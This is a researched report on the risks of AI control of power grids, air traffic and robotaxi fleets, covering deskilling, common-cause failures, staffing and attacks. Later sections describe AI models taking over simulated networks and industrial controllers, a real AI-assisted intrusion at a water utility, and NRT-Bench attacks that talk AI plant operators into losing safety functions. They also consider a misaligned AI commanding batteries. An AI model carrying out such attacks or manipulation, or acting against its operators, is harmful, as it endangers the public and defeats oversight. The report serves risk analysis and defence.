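The drop of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. However, this was a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested a heavier workload as one possible cause in comments published by the Science Media Centre (2025). The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, which suggests that the growths they missed were mostly less dangerous.

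A literature review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, identified this as the only study with direct evidence of clinicians losing skill after exposure to AI. A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before using AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 per cent with AI, then to 36.3 per cent without it. After adjustment, neither group's detection rate in the last phase differed significantly from its rate in the first.

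The two results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days in the same months, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so a lapse in attention could have appeared in Poland and worn off in Norway. The experienced Norwegians also got no measurable benefit from the AI and may never have relied on it much. The Polish case is more relevant to a control room, where software would fail while the staff were still used to having it, and they wouldn't have months to readjust.

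Evidence from other kinds of work with AI is weaker. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people lose the ability to engage with a system that seldom needs them, and cites programmers who find it hard to fix even simple faults in code that AI agents wrote. This evidence is mostly self-reported, and a programmer can usually stop and read the code, unlike a controller with aircraft converging.

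### What carries over to control rooms

The size of the effect in colonoscopy is almost no use for estimating the effect in grids or air traffic. A doctor starts each examination afresh, with the instrument already in hand, so the Polish study tested only skill, not awareness or time. It does show that experienced people might become less observant within three months.

The difference between hand skills and thinking skills probably carries over better, because it appeared in both the 1971 experiment and the later one. That is worrying for control rooms, where nearly all the work depends on thinking skills. Grid operators and air traffic controllers keep track of a changing situation, recall procedures and anticipate what will happen next.

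AI tools can take over this work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes software that predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead and recommends conflict-free paths, so that controllers no longer have to simulate flights in their heads. But controllers also rely on that mental simulation to keep track of where every aircraft is. If a controller needed ten minutes to work this out from scratch, every airliner in the sector would meanwhile have flown about 80 nautical miles. Controllers who take over from a colleague normally do it faster with the help of a briefing, but software that has failed might not be able to give one.

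Driverless fleets depend less on practised skill. Recovery crews mostly need to drive a car, which they probably do every day. Remote staff have to understand an unfamiliar scene quickly, but the much bigger limit is that there are so few of them per vehicle.

### Who is on duty

The United States is short of air traffic controllers even before automation replaces any of them. In a plan published in May, the FAA (2026) set a target of 12,563 fully certified controllers. In April it had about 11,000, roughly 1,560 (12 per cent) short of the target. In September, WWNO put the shortage in the thousands, which seems too high unless it counted differently.

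Another 4,000 people were in training, about 1,000 of them experienced controllers who had moved to a new facility. A new recruit can take more than two years to become certified. The FAA plans to hire 2,200 controllers in fiscal year 2026, 2,300 in 2027 and 2,400 in 2028.

Controllers generally have to retire at 56. The FAA's announcement doesn't forecast retirements, but if careers last 25 years and ages are evenly spread, about 440 of the 11,000 retire each year. Over two years the agency would have to replace nearly 900 retirees and fill the gap of 1,560, so about 2,400 of the 4,000 trainees would have to qualify. That seems possible, although the estimate leaves out resignations. The target is based on forecast demand, so it presumably includes no reserve for a day when software fails in many sectors at once.

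Nobody seems to publish a comparable count or a forecast of retirements for grid control rooms. This is a serious gap in the evidence for premise 3, because a utility could lose most of its staff with manual experience within a few years without outsiders knowing. Picault and Goubet (2026) write in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* that expert operators have growing workloads and little capacity to mentor newcomers. If that is common, experienced operators may retire before passing on what they know.

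### Keeping people in practice

Training is the usual answer to these problems, and some evidence supports it. Boet and colleagues reported in 2011 that doctors retained a complex procedural skill for at least a year after a single session in a realistic simulator. But in the 747 experiment, the seven pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest, though with so few pilots a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected. Casner and colleagues suggest that such practice may cover only a few familiar failures.

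Bainbridge wrote that training must teach general strategies rather than specific responses, because a trainer can't simulate a fault that nobody has imagined. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is trying this with grid operators in its simulated control room. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes earlier sessions with staff from four utilities, in which the trainer interrupted the simulation to ask what had changed, what state the grid was in and what would happen next. The researchers learned that the operators' thinking went beyond awareness of the situation and moved quickly to plans for action.

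The laboratory's newer course teaches critical thinking, and an example version lasts 12 hours. Operators first face a simulated emergency with no guidance, then take lessons and exercises, and finish with another case. The researchers record which displays each operator opens after a fault and compare them with the best sequence:

content accuracy = correct steps ÷ (correct steps + unnecessary steps + missed steps)

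order accuracy = longest run of shared steps in the right order ÷ all shared steps

The steps in such a run need not be consecutive. Suppose the best sequence has five steps, and an operator takes four of them plus one unnecessary one. The two sequences share four of six distinct steps, so content accuracy is 67 per cent. If three of the four shared steps are in the right order, order accuracy is 75 per cent. Fallon describes these measures as ways to evaluate training, but a utility could also use them to track skill decay by repeating the exercise every few months with its AI tools switched off.

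Simulator practice need not cost much. If each of the 11,000 American controllers spent 12 hours in a simulator twice a year, the training would take 264,000 working hours. That equals the time of about 147 full-time controllers at 1,800 hours each, or just over 1 per cent of the workforce. Simulators, trainers and travel would add to the cost. The larger problem is that the hours have to come from controllers who already work compulsory overtime, so training is probably among the first things a short-staffed facility will postpone.

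Manual practice on the job maintains awareness as well as skill. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, which some operators would take on willingly. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

In air traffic control, the capacity lost to manual practice depends on how much extra traffic the automation allows. If automation doubles the number of aircraft a sector can hold, controllers have to halve the traffic before practising by hand. Doing so for half an hour in an eight-hour shift would reduce the sector's capacity over the shift by about 3 per cent. Practising only at quiet times would lose almost no capacity, but a controller who regularly handles six aircraft by hand may still not be ready for 15.

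Planting false recommendations in live software would test whether people are paying attention, but Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators stop trusting it. Telling staff immediately afterwards that the error was a test might prevent that loss of trust. A simulator avoids the problem, but people using one know that something is about to go wrong.

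Certification could make practice harder to postpone. American pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but after six months they lose the right to fly by instruments, which is mentally more demanding. Under a similar rule for control rooms, operators could serve as the fallback for an AI tool only if they had done the same work unaided, at a realistic load, in the past six months. Grid operators already need certificates, and the Pacific Northwest laboratory's training earns credit towards them, so part of what such a rule would need already exists.

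AI may also help train the people who would have to take over from it. Picault and Goubet propose an assistant that would let trainees explore grid simulations without first mastering each program, and suggest alternative approaches as an experienced colleague might. The FAA expects more advanced simulators, which don't have to involve AI, to cut training times by up to 27 per cent, or from two years to about a year and a half.

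The medical evidence on learning with AI is mixed. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with the AI performed better later, but the comparison included only six doctors. The less experienced doctors in Norway improved while the AI was on but showed no statistically clear benefit afterwards. Bainbridge would say this is because people who follow a computer's advice get no practice in working out the answer themselves. A training assistant could provide that practice by requiring trainees to commit to a plan before it shows its own.

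Tools for live operation could do something similar. GridOptions, one of the first AI decision aids in a grid control room, gives operators several plans for relieving an overloaded line and leaves them in full control, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*. Choosing among plans exercises operators' judgement more than approving a single one does. But they still don't have to think of a plan themselves, as they did before the tool arrived and would have to do again if it failed.

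## When one fault disables the fallback too

A well-practised operator still needs a working telephone and a screen that shows where the aircraft are. If the event that stops the automated control also disables them (a common-cause failure), practice doesn't help much.

### The beta factor

Suppose a system and its backup each have a 0.01 probability of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, the probability that both fail on the same day is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or about once in 27 years.

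Nuclear engineers in the 1970s introduced a simple correction, the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fixed share β of each component's failures have a cause that hits both. For a failure probability p,

P(both fail) = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With p at 0.01 and β at 0.1, the probability of a double failure is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011. That is eleven times what it would be if the failures were independent, and it means a double failure every two and a half years instead of every 27.

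Nearly all of the total comes from the shared term, so adding more copies hardly helps. A third identical unit, exposed to the shared causes, lowers the chance of losing everything by only 7 per cent, while reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the chance of losing the original pair by more than 80 per cent. A company with money for one improvement should usually look for causes of failure that its two systems share before it buys a third.

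The model's weak point is β, which engineers often have to estimate from checklists or similar equipment because shared failures are rare. For identical software given identical input, β can be close to 1. The backup of Britain's flight plan system, for example, failed within about 20 seconds of the main one.

### Shared supply: the New Jersey fibre cut

On 21 September 2026, the FAA stopped arrivals at the three main New York airports, Philadelphia, Boston and two smaller airports, according to Khaleej Times' *Thousands of US flights disrupted as telecom line outage hit airports* (2026). A data circuit had failed at the Philadelphia facility that also handles flights into Newark. A construction crew had cut the backup, a fibre line through New Jersey.

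New Jersey Transit said the crew had been digging at one of its work sites, 10 feet from the utility markings. Early coverage, including *FAA grounds flights at major Northeast airports after fiber line cut* (Sorace and Compton, 2026), blamed an Amtrak crew, but Amtrak said it was not responsible. Newark received no commercial flights for about eight hours. Airlines delayed or cancelled about 9,500 flights nationwide, according to Travel Noire's *How A Cut Fiber-Optic Cable Helped Disrupt Thousands Of Flights Across America*, which cites Reuters.

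It took two faults, not just one failed cable, to ground flights across the region, as *Telecom Failure Disrupts Northeast Air Traffic* (Ryan, 2026) shows. Nobody has reported a common cause, so the two may have coincided by chance.

Such coincidences are less surprising than they sound. Suppose each of two lines breaks once a year and takes 13 hours to repair, which was FAA head Bryan Bedford's estimate for the New Jersey cut. They would be down together about once in 340 years. But a country with 170 such facilities would have a double failure about every two years. If a broken backup goes unnoticed for a month because nothing is using it, each facility would have a double failure about every 12 years. Regular tests of idle lines would prevent most of these.

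The cut shows how much can depend on one supply. Losing a single facility's communications stopped traffic at several airports, and the overflow then forced Boston and Washington's Reagan airport to halt flights. The nationwide ground stop on 13 November is a better example of a common-cause failure, because trouble at one radio site affected both the primary and backup lines.

Bedford said on the day of the fibre cut that each physical line has "one redundancy and if we lose that, there's no more", FedScoop reports. He wants to send the data through cloud services, which can offer several paths. The FAA is also replacing copper lines with a mixture of fibre, 5G wireless and satellite links. The mixture helps because a satellite link would still work if a digger cut two fibres in the same trench.

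### Shared software: the CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike makes security software that many large organisations run on nearly all their computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that made Windows machines crash, and crash again when they restarted. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already reached 8.5 million computers. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but they included many at airlines, hospitals and banks.

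A spare computer was no use if it ran the same security software and had received the same update. Some customers stayed a version behind as a precaution, but that setting covered only the main program, not the small data files that CrowdStrike sent out several times a day. One of those files caused the failure. Somebody had to go to many of the machines in person and delete the file by hand.

Airlines switched to doing some tasks by hand. Staff in India wrote out boarding passes, and staff at some airports wrote departure times on whiteboards. This worked tolerably because more clerks could write more passes. Assigning crews to flights is much harder to do by hand, because each crew has to be in the right city, qualified for the aircraft and within its legal working hours, and every change affects later flights. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, largely because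 its crew-tracking software couldn't catch up with the changes after it came back online. Other large US airlines recovered sooner.

The FAA's own systems kept working, so controllers could still keep aircraft apart. Southwest Airlines flew almost normally. Passengers as a whole were better off because the airlines did not all use the same software.

### Identical behaviour: data centres in Virginia

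The third kind of common-cause failure can happen without a shared cable or faulty program. On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia. Automatic switches tried to put the line back into service, as they normally do, and each attempt caused another brief dip in voltage. According to NERC's *Incident Review*, there were six dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds, and the grid's protection cleared each fault correctly.

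Data centres in the area nevertheless dropped about 1,500 megawatts of demand. Many had a control that counts dips. It typically moves the building to its own backup power after three dips in a minute and keeps it there until someone reconnects it by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and stayed off for hours.

Every building's fallback had worked, but all of them acting at the same time caused a problem for the grid. Frequency and voltage rose because the power stations were suddenly producing more than customers were using. The rise was small this time, and operators brought the voltage down by disconnecting equipment that supports it.

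The timings in NERC's review suggest that a small change in settings might have prevented most of this. No one-minute period contained more than four dips, so a counting scheme set to disconnect a site after five would not have triggered. Shalin Savalia, who designs data centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues in POWER's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026) that companies copied reference designs from campus to campus, and "correlated design produced correlated tripping". He wants them to stop using the counting schemes and coordinate their settings with the grid's. He admits this costs money, because a disturbance would reach further into the building before the backup takes over, and some older equipment can't tolerate that.

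NERC followed the Virginia event with a series of warnings, and on 4 May 2026 it issued a Level 3 alert, its highest. *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid* (Marshall, 2026) quotes an analyst who says it was only the third in NERC's history. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) lists seven actions for grid companies, including collecting data centres' protection settings, studying how much demand one fault could remove, testing data centres before they open and setting up direct communication with them. Companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but faced no penalty if they had taken none of the actions.

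The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told Marshall that better communication in Virginia had "greatly reduced" such events and perhaps eliminated them in some cases. Eleven weeks later, on 22 July, Virginia had the largest such event PJM has experienced, according to *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026). A single line failed, and 2,970 megawatts of data centres switched to backup power. The resulting jump in voltage caused another 1,099 megawatts to drop off the grid. Demand across PJM's territory fell by about 3,800 megawatts, somewhat less than the two losses combined.

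The second wave is the most worrying detail, because each disconnection made the next more likely. In the Iberian blackout, too, high voltage caused disconnections that raised the voltage further, but in Virginia this stopped after two rounds. PJM brought generation and demand back within the required limits in nine minutes, when the rules allow 30, and reported no significant effect on reliability. Still, the event was two and a half times the size of the one in 2024.

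Binding rules are on the way. Six days before the July event, FERC (2026), the federal energy regulator, ordered NERC to file a first set of standards by the end of December. NERC filed proposals in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). PJM expects the most relevant rule, a requirement to stay connected through brief disturbances, only in a later set in 2027. PJM has meanwhile proposed its own version, and Texas has had one since August.

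The draft that passed NERC's final ballot covers sites of 50 megawatts or more, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). But the danger in Virginia came from sites having the same settings rather than from the size of any one site. A hundred 40-megawatt sites with identical settings could produce an event as large as July's, and the draft would cover none of them.

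AI training creates a smaller version of the same problem within one building, where tens of thousands of chips start and pause together. Demand may drop by 300 megawatts in moments and return just as suddenly, according to *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks* (Behr, 2026). The chip maker Nvidia says its newer systems smooth out these swings.

### Whether AI makes failures more alike

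A better tool can reduce the number of failures and still make the worst day worse. Suppose ten neighbouring grids each use a different forecasting program, and each program makes a serious error one day in 100. That adds up to about 36 errors a year, nearly always one at a time, so a grid with a bad forecast can buy power from the other nine. If all ten switch to the same AI model, which makes a serious error only one day in 200, the total falls to about 18 a year. But if the model always errs on every grid at once, those 18 errors fall on about two days, when no grid has a neighbour with power to spare.

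Real overlap would be smaller, though by an unknown amount, because each grid would give the model different local data. No published incident in a grid control room or an air traffic centre has involved separate AI systems making the same mistake at the same time, so this part of the argument is conjecture.

The concentration of suppliers is better documented. The FAA is extending one company's flow-management tool to all 22 of its regional centres, and a platform that controls home batteries can send one instruction to a very large number of devices. The CrowdStrike failure wasn't an AI failure, but it shows the damage a faulty central update can do.

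AI could also make failures more independent. Software that watches network traffic might detect a dead backup line within minutes. AI might also compare cable maps with construction permits and find that two supposedly separate lines run through the same trench, a tedious check that people tend to put off. When a line fails, software can reroute data faster than staff can. These expectations are reasonable, but there is little evidence yet of how much AI would add to ordinary monitoring and routing programs. Rerouting through the cloud can also replace one shared weakness with another. In October 2025, a fault at one group of Amazon data centres in Virginia disrupted services at many companies that had little else in common.

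The risk depends largely on whether AI is added to existing systems or replaces them. A grid operator that runs a new model beside its old program has two different ways of noticing trouble. If it retires the old program to save money, and its neighbours buy the same model, they all lose some protection, even if the new model is better than anything they had before.

### A blackout, a stalled fleet and fewer flights

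It is five o'clock on a winter afternoon in 2032, in an invented region with many data centres and 6,000 robotaxis. A transmission line fails, data centres switch to backup power, and the voltage climbs until power stations disconnect and the region loses power. Traffic signals go out and robotaxis stop at junctions. Mobile networks fail, so remote staff can't connect to the cars, and repair crews get stuck in traffic. Air traffic centres lose some of their data lines and cut the number of flights.

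Parts of this have happened. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals, and that experts suspected the cars stopped because they lost contact. Waymo later attributed the stops mainly to a backlog of requests, so the role of lost contact remains uncertain.

| Link | Status | Basis |
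|---|---|---|
| One line fault makes thousands of megawatts of data centres leave | Observed | Virginia, July 2026 |
| Their departure causes a regional blackout | Assumed | The July event stopped after two waves |
| A blackout leaves robotaxis standing in the road | Observed | San Francisco, 2025 |
| A blackout takes out mobile networks | Observed | San Francisco, as Axios reports |
| Lost mobile contact strands the cars | Assumed | Experts suspected it in San Francisco |
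| Stopped cars delay the crews who restore power | Assumed | Waymo cars did obstruct firefighters heading to the substation fire |
| Lost data lines reduce air traffic across a region | Observed | New Jersey, September 2026 |
| The blackout takes out those data lines | Assumed | Control centres have generators, but the networks they use may fail |

Fewer flights would be hard on passengers but would hardly affect power grids or vehicle fleets. The dangerous dependence is among electricity, telephones and roads, because repair crews need working phones and clear roads to restore power, and the phones need power.

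Suppose the grid has lost its remote controls and 50 crews have to visit 300 substations, six each. With half an hour of driving and half an hour of work per visit, they finish in six hours. If blocked roads triple the driving time, each visit takes two hours and the job takes 12. But the batteries at the mobile masts run out after eight hours, when each crew still has two visits left. Without phones, those visits take three hours each, so the crews finish after 14 hours and the blackout lasts more than twice as long as it would have with clear roads.

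The chain of failures would be milder where utilities have their own radio networks, as many do. Traffic also thins out during the evening, and data centres running on their own generators leave more of the first restored power for everyone else. The whole chain is therefore much less likely than any one link. Studying it is mainly useful for finding cheap ways to break it, such as larger batteries at mobile masts. California already requires 72 hours of backup power at many mobile sites, but only in areas with a high fire risk.

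### Making backups fail separately

Buying from two suppliers lowers β less for software than one might expect. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of the same program without consulting one another. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because different people found the same parts of the problem hard. Two AI models trained on much the same data could well fail together too. A backup that works on a different principle is safer, such as a simple rule behind a complex model or a satellite link behind a cable.

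Equipment that can work without a network doesn't depend on that shared supply. Waymo's fix for dark traffic signals only partly achieves this, because the car still needs a message that the area is blacked out, and that message may have to travel over a mobile network that has just lost power. A car that switched to the cautious four-way-stop rule on its own whenever it lost contact would not need the message.

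Staggered updates protect a backup best if it always stays behind the main system, say by a month. A new fault then reaches the main system while the backup still runs the old version. CrowdStrike's customers discovered that the delay has to cover every kind of file. A delay also doesn't protect against old faults, such as the one in Britain's flight plan software, which was presumably in the previous month's version too.

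## Attackers, misaligned AI and the new routes to control

The fibre cut in New Jersey and the faulty CrowdStrike update were accidents, but someone could cause similar failures on purpose. Premise 4 is that attackers, or a misaligned AI, will be able to use the control that passes to AI. There is strong evidence that AI makes it cheaper and easier to break into computer networks, but much less that it helps anyone do lasting physical damage. The evidence on misaligned AI so far shows that AI agents sometimes act without permission, but no known case has involved a power grid, a vehicle fleet or air traffic.

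### Three ways to misuse the same batteries

Suppose a utility gives AI software direct control of 1,000 megawatts of batteries. An attacker could break into the utility's network and send harmful commands to the batteries. An attacker could also trick the AI into sending those commands without breaking in, perhaps with a false report of an emergency. Or the AI could be misaligned and send them in pursuit of its own aims.

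Firewalls, passwords and separate networks are the main defence against a break-in. They do less to protect an AI from false information, which can arrive through a channel that the utility keeps open on purpose. They do very little against a misaligned AI, because the software already has permission to command the batteries and a firewall lets valid commands from an authorised program through. A firewall can still keep the AI out of systems it was never meant to reach.

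A fixed limit enforced by separate equipment helps in all three cases. If the batteries' total output can change by no more than 50 megawatts a minute, withdrawing all 1,000 megawatts takes 20 minutes instead of a second or two. Other plants can make up the difference while staff disconnect the AI. The utility gives up some of the batteries' speed, and it has to exempt each battery's automatic response to a falling frequency.

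| Safeguard | Outsider breaks in | Outsider misleads the AI | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewalls and separate networks | Main defence | Little help if the false information uses a permitted channel | Protect other systems, but not the ones it runs |
| Checking data against independent measurements | Exposes false readings | Main defence | Little help |
| Second approval for risky actions | Helps if the intruder can't bypass it | Helps if the approver isn't fooled too | Helps if the approver can judge the action |
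| Fixed limits outside the AI | Help if the intruder can't change them | Help | Help if the AI can't change them |
| Manual fallback | Shortens the harm | Shortens the harm | Shortens the harm if staff can shut the AI out |

### How much AI helps someone break in

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated networks for AI models to attack. One, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

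AISI also tests models on a simulated industrial system called Cooling Tower. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the test as a seven-step attack. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computing, so the failure gave little evidence of its ability with industrial equipment. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

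The rise from three successes in ten attempts to six could be luck, because three out of ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The longer trend is clearer. In February AISI estimated that the length of cyber task the best models complete 80 per cent of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months, compared with its estimate of eight months the previous November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both then did better than the 4.7-month trend.

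In December AISI reported results from Zero Energy, a much harder network that imitates a research company, not a power plant. It has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The network took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

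AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some of the network's protections. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and no person or AI was responding to intrusions. But no human expert was helping the models, and AISI describes the results as a lower bound on the models' capabilities.

These tools could also increase the number of possible attackers, as the title of RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests. They mostly help a state agency work faster, because it already has people who can take over a company network, but they give someone with a grudge and a few hundred dollars an ability that they didn't have.

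### Why a working plant is different

An attacker who gets into a plant's control system still has to push a process into a harmful state and keep it there. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this stage in *PLCBench* by connecting four commercial industrial controllers to simulated processes, such as heating a liquid or filling tanks. AI agents that could already reach a controller over the network had to hold the process in a harmful state for 30 seconds.

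Five models succeeded in 75 of their 240 combined runs. In 98 runs, the agent never read any data from the controller. In another 62, it changed settings that mattered to the process but couldn't sustain the harmful state. The plant's control and safety logic kept counteracting its changes, and some goals required balancing several quantities at once.

The need for physical knowledge is therefore a real obstacle, but a plant's own data can partly remove it. In a set of matched runs, the researchers gave the agents more detailed information about the process. Among runs that made a relevant change, the share that succeeded rose from 44 to 64 per cent. Zhou and colleagues recommend that plants separate access to detailed monitoring data from permission to make changes.

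The best model, GPT-5.5, succeeded in 38 of 48 runs, or 79 per cent. A large blackout usually requires trouble at many sites. If an attacker needed 30 independent successes, each with a 79 per cent chance, the chance of getting them all would be less than one in a thousand. But successes at sites with identical equipment would not be independent. GPT-5.5 succeeded in all 12 runs on one make of controller and in only 6 of 12 on another, so a utility that buys several makes gets some protection.

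Booz Allen, an American consultancy, used a more complete mock factory with hundreds of real devices. Its AI models met all eight objectives, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). For the last one, they took control of a robotic arm and moved it. In one run, the models went from getting past the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. They had to pause for human approval before taking any physical action, and Booz Allen didn't test whether they could do lasting damage.

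A third test covered only planning. Sabin (2026), *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that the security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial systems, and three of them produced workable attack plans in about 90 per cent of attempts. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* adds that the plans sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access the attacker wouldn't have. Frenos hasn't named the models, and both it and Booz Allen sell services to worried companies, so outsiders should repeat their tests before anyone relies on the percentages.

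All these simulations probably overstate what would happen at a well-run plant, mainly because no defenders respond to the attack. The models AISI tested were not penalised for setting off alarms. The testing company Irregular measured the ability to avoid detection separately. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100 per cent on simulated network attacks but only 52 per cent on evasion, compared with 94 and 51 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular thought the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A real plant may also have unusual old equipment with little public documentation, and operators who would notice an overheating tank.

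On the other hand, a test with a small budget and simple tools can understate what a determined attacker could do. Real attackers can also try many plants and need only one success. A model with a 1 per cent chance of success against each well-defended plant would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent attempts. But most utilities are small, so it would probably succeed at one where the maximum damage is low. Failed attempts can also do harm, since industrial equipment may react badly to unexpected network traffic, as Sabin points out.

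### What attackers have done with AI

The best-documented AI-assisted attempt on an industrial system failed. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations, including the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's models to analyse the stolen data. *AI in the Breach*, a report by Dragos, an industrial security company that helped to investigate, says the attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. Claude itself identified the utility's control systems as important and one server as a possible way into them.

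Its attempts to get in failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems. The AI saved time and supplied knowledge that the attacker lacked, but it used familiar techniques. Dragos also says it has not seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure. Dragos sells protection against such attacks, so its restraint is fairly convincing.

Attacks with physical effects have happened anyway. Help Net Security reports that in the six months to October 2026, attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven American states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and put a British gas-turbine plant out of action for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed any of these attacks to AI, but the attackers may have used it without leaving signs.

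### Faster repairs and slow replacement

The same models can help a system's owners find its faults. Over two weeks, staff at AISI used several of them to search a test copy of the institute's own research platform, then fixed several real problems. A basic alerting system missed the agents' activity, though. AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expect AI to help detect and investigate attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. But for defenders too, a high test score doesn't necessarily carry over to real systems, as the British government's *When AI leaves the lab* cautions.

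AI companies can also refuse to help attackers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These refusals don't protect anyone from open-weight models, which people can download and alter. In 2025 AISI found that such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones on cyber tasks. A later AISI comparison found a narrower gap, but it was made before the jump in ability that came with Mythos Preview, so the gap could now be wider again.

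Sceptics can also point out that disruption is hard to sustain. The 2015 outage in Ukraine lasted hours. In the controller tests, 115 runs kept a process in an abnormal state for five seconds, but 40 of those never held the full harmful state for 30 seconds. Attackers have also done less than they could have. In Poland, for example, they left wind and solar farms generating.

This restraint may not last. In February 2024 CISA and its partners warned that hackers working for the Chinese state had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to be ready for a crisis. A government has reasons to wait, since using its access would reveal it and invite retaliation. Criminals and lone attackers have less to lose. Yeni Şafak mentions a recent French case in which hackers tampered with supermarket refrigeration to spoil food and start fires.

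Sceptics of AI for defence usually point out that industrial equipment stays in service for decades. A company that replaces its controllers at an even pace over 25 years would have replaced less than 3 per cent of them in the eight months between AISI's April and December results. Software updates are quicker, but testing and installing them can interrupt a service that has to keep running, and many operators are short of staff and money, according to Sabin. An operator might need years to fix a hundred faults that AI found in an afternoon.

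The reply is strong for connected equipment that is hard to update, but weaker for the oldest equipment, some of which, like the manual controls in Ukraine's substations, has no connection to attack. An operator can also protect a faulty controller without replacing it, by cutting off the routes to it or by placing a newer device in front of it that blocks dangerous commands. AI could help decide which faults to handle this way. So defenders won't necessarily fall behind attackers, but they need money for engineers as well as software that finds faults.

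### Persuading an AI to make the mistake

An attacker who can't get into a control system might still be able to talk to the AI that runs it. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a nuclear plant's control room in which five AI agents played the operators. The attacker could only send messages, for example by pretending to be a manager or a supplier. The researchers replayed the same 149 recorded attacks, each up to ten messages long, against teams based on four different models. Depending on the model, the plant lost a critical safety function in 8.7 to 12.1 per cent of the attacks.

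In an earlier comparison, the attacker adapted its messages to each team as it went along. The plant lost a safety function in 23.7 per cent of sessions with GPT-5.4-mini, compared with 11.4 per cent in the replay, and in 37.5 per cent with Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 8.7 per cent. A live attacker is probably more dangerous than a recording, though the two sets of attacks also differed in other ways.

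With ten extra software checks, the rate fell from 27.1 to 20.2 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini but rose from 36.4 to 38.5 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. The small rise could be chance, but the checks clearly didn't help that model much. A supplier therefore can't assume that safeguards tested with one model will work with another.

Of the 149 recorded attacks, 50 defeated at least one model, but none defeated all four. If all four had to approve each action, none of these attacks would have succeeded. Lee and colleagues treat that as a best case, because an attacker could write new messages aimed at all four models. Requiring unanimous approval can also block actions that the plant needs. If each model independently refuses 2 per cent of necessary actions, the four together block nearly 8 per cent.

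The simulator is an abstract text model, and two of the four AI models are small versions of their makers' products. Real reactors also have automatic protection that doesn't take messages, so the percentages can't be used to estimate the risk of a nuclear accident. But they show that AI operators can be fooled, even when colleagues check their work, which matters to a grid operator deciding whether to let a model read its incoming messages.

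### Agents that went beyond their instructions

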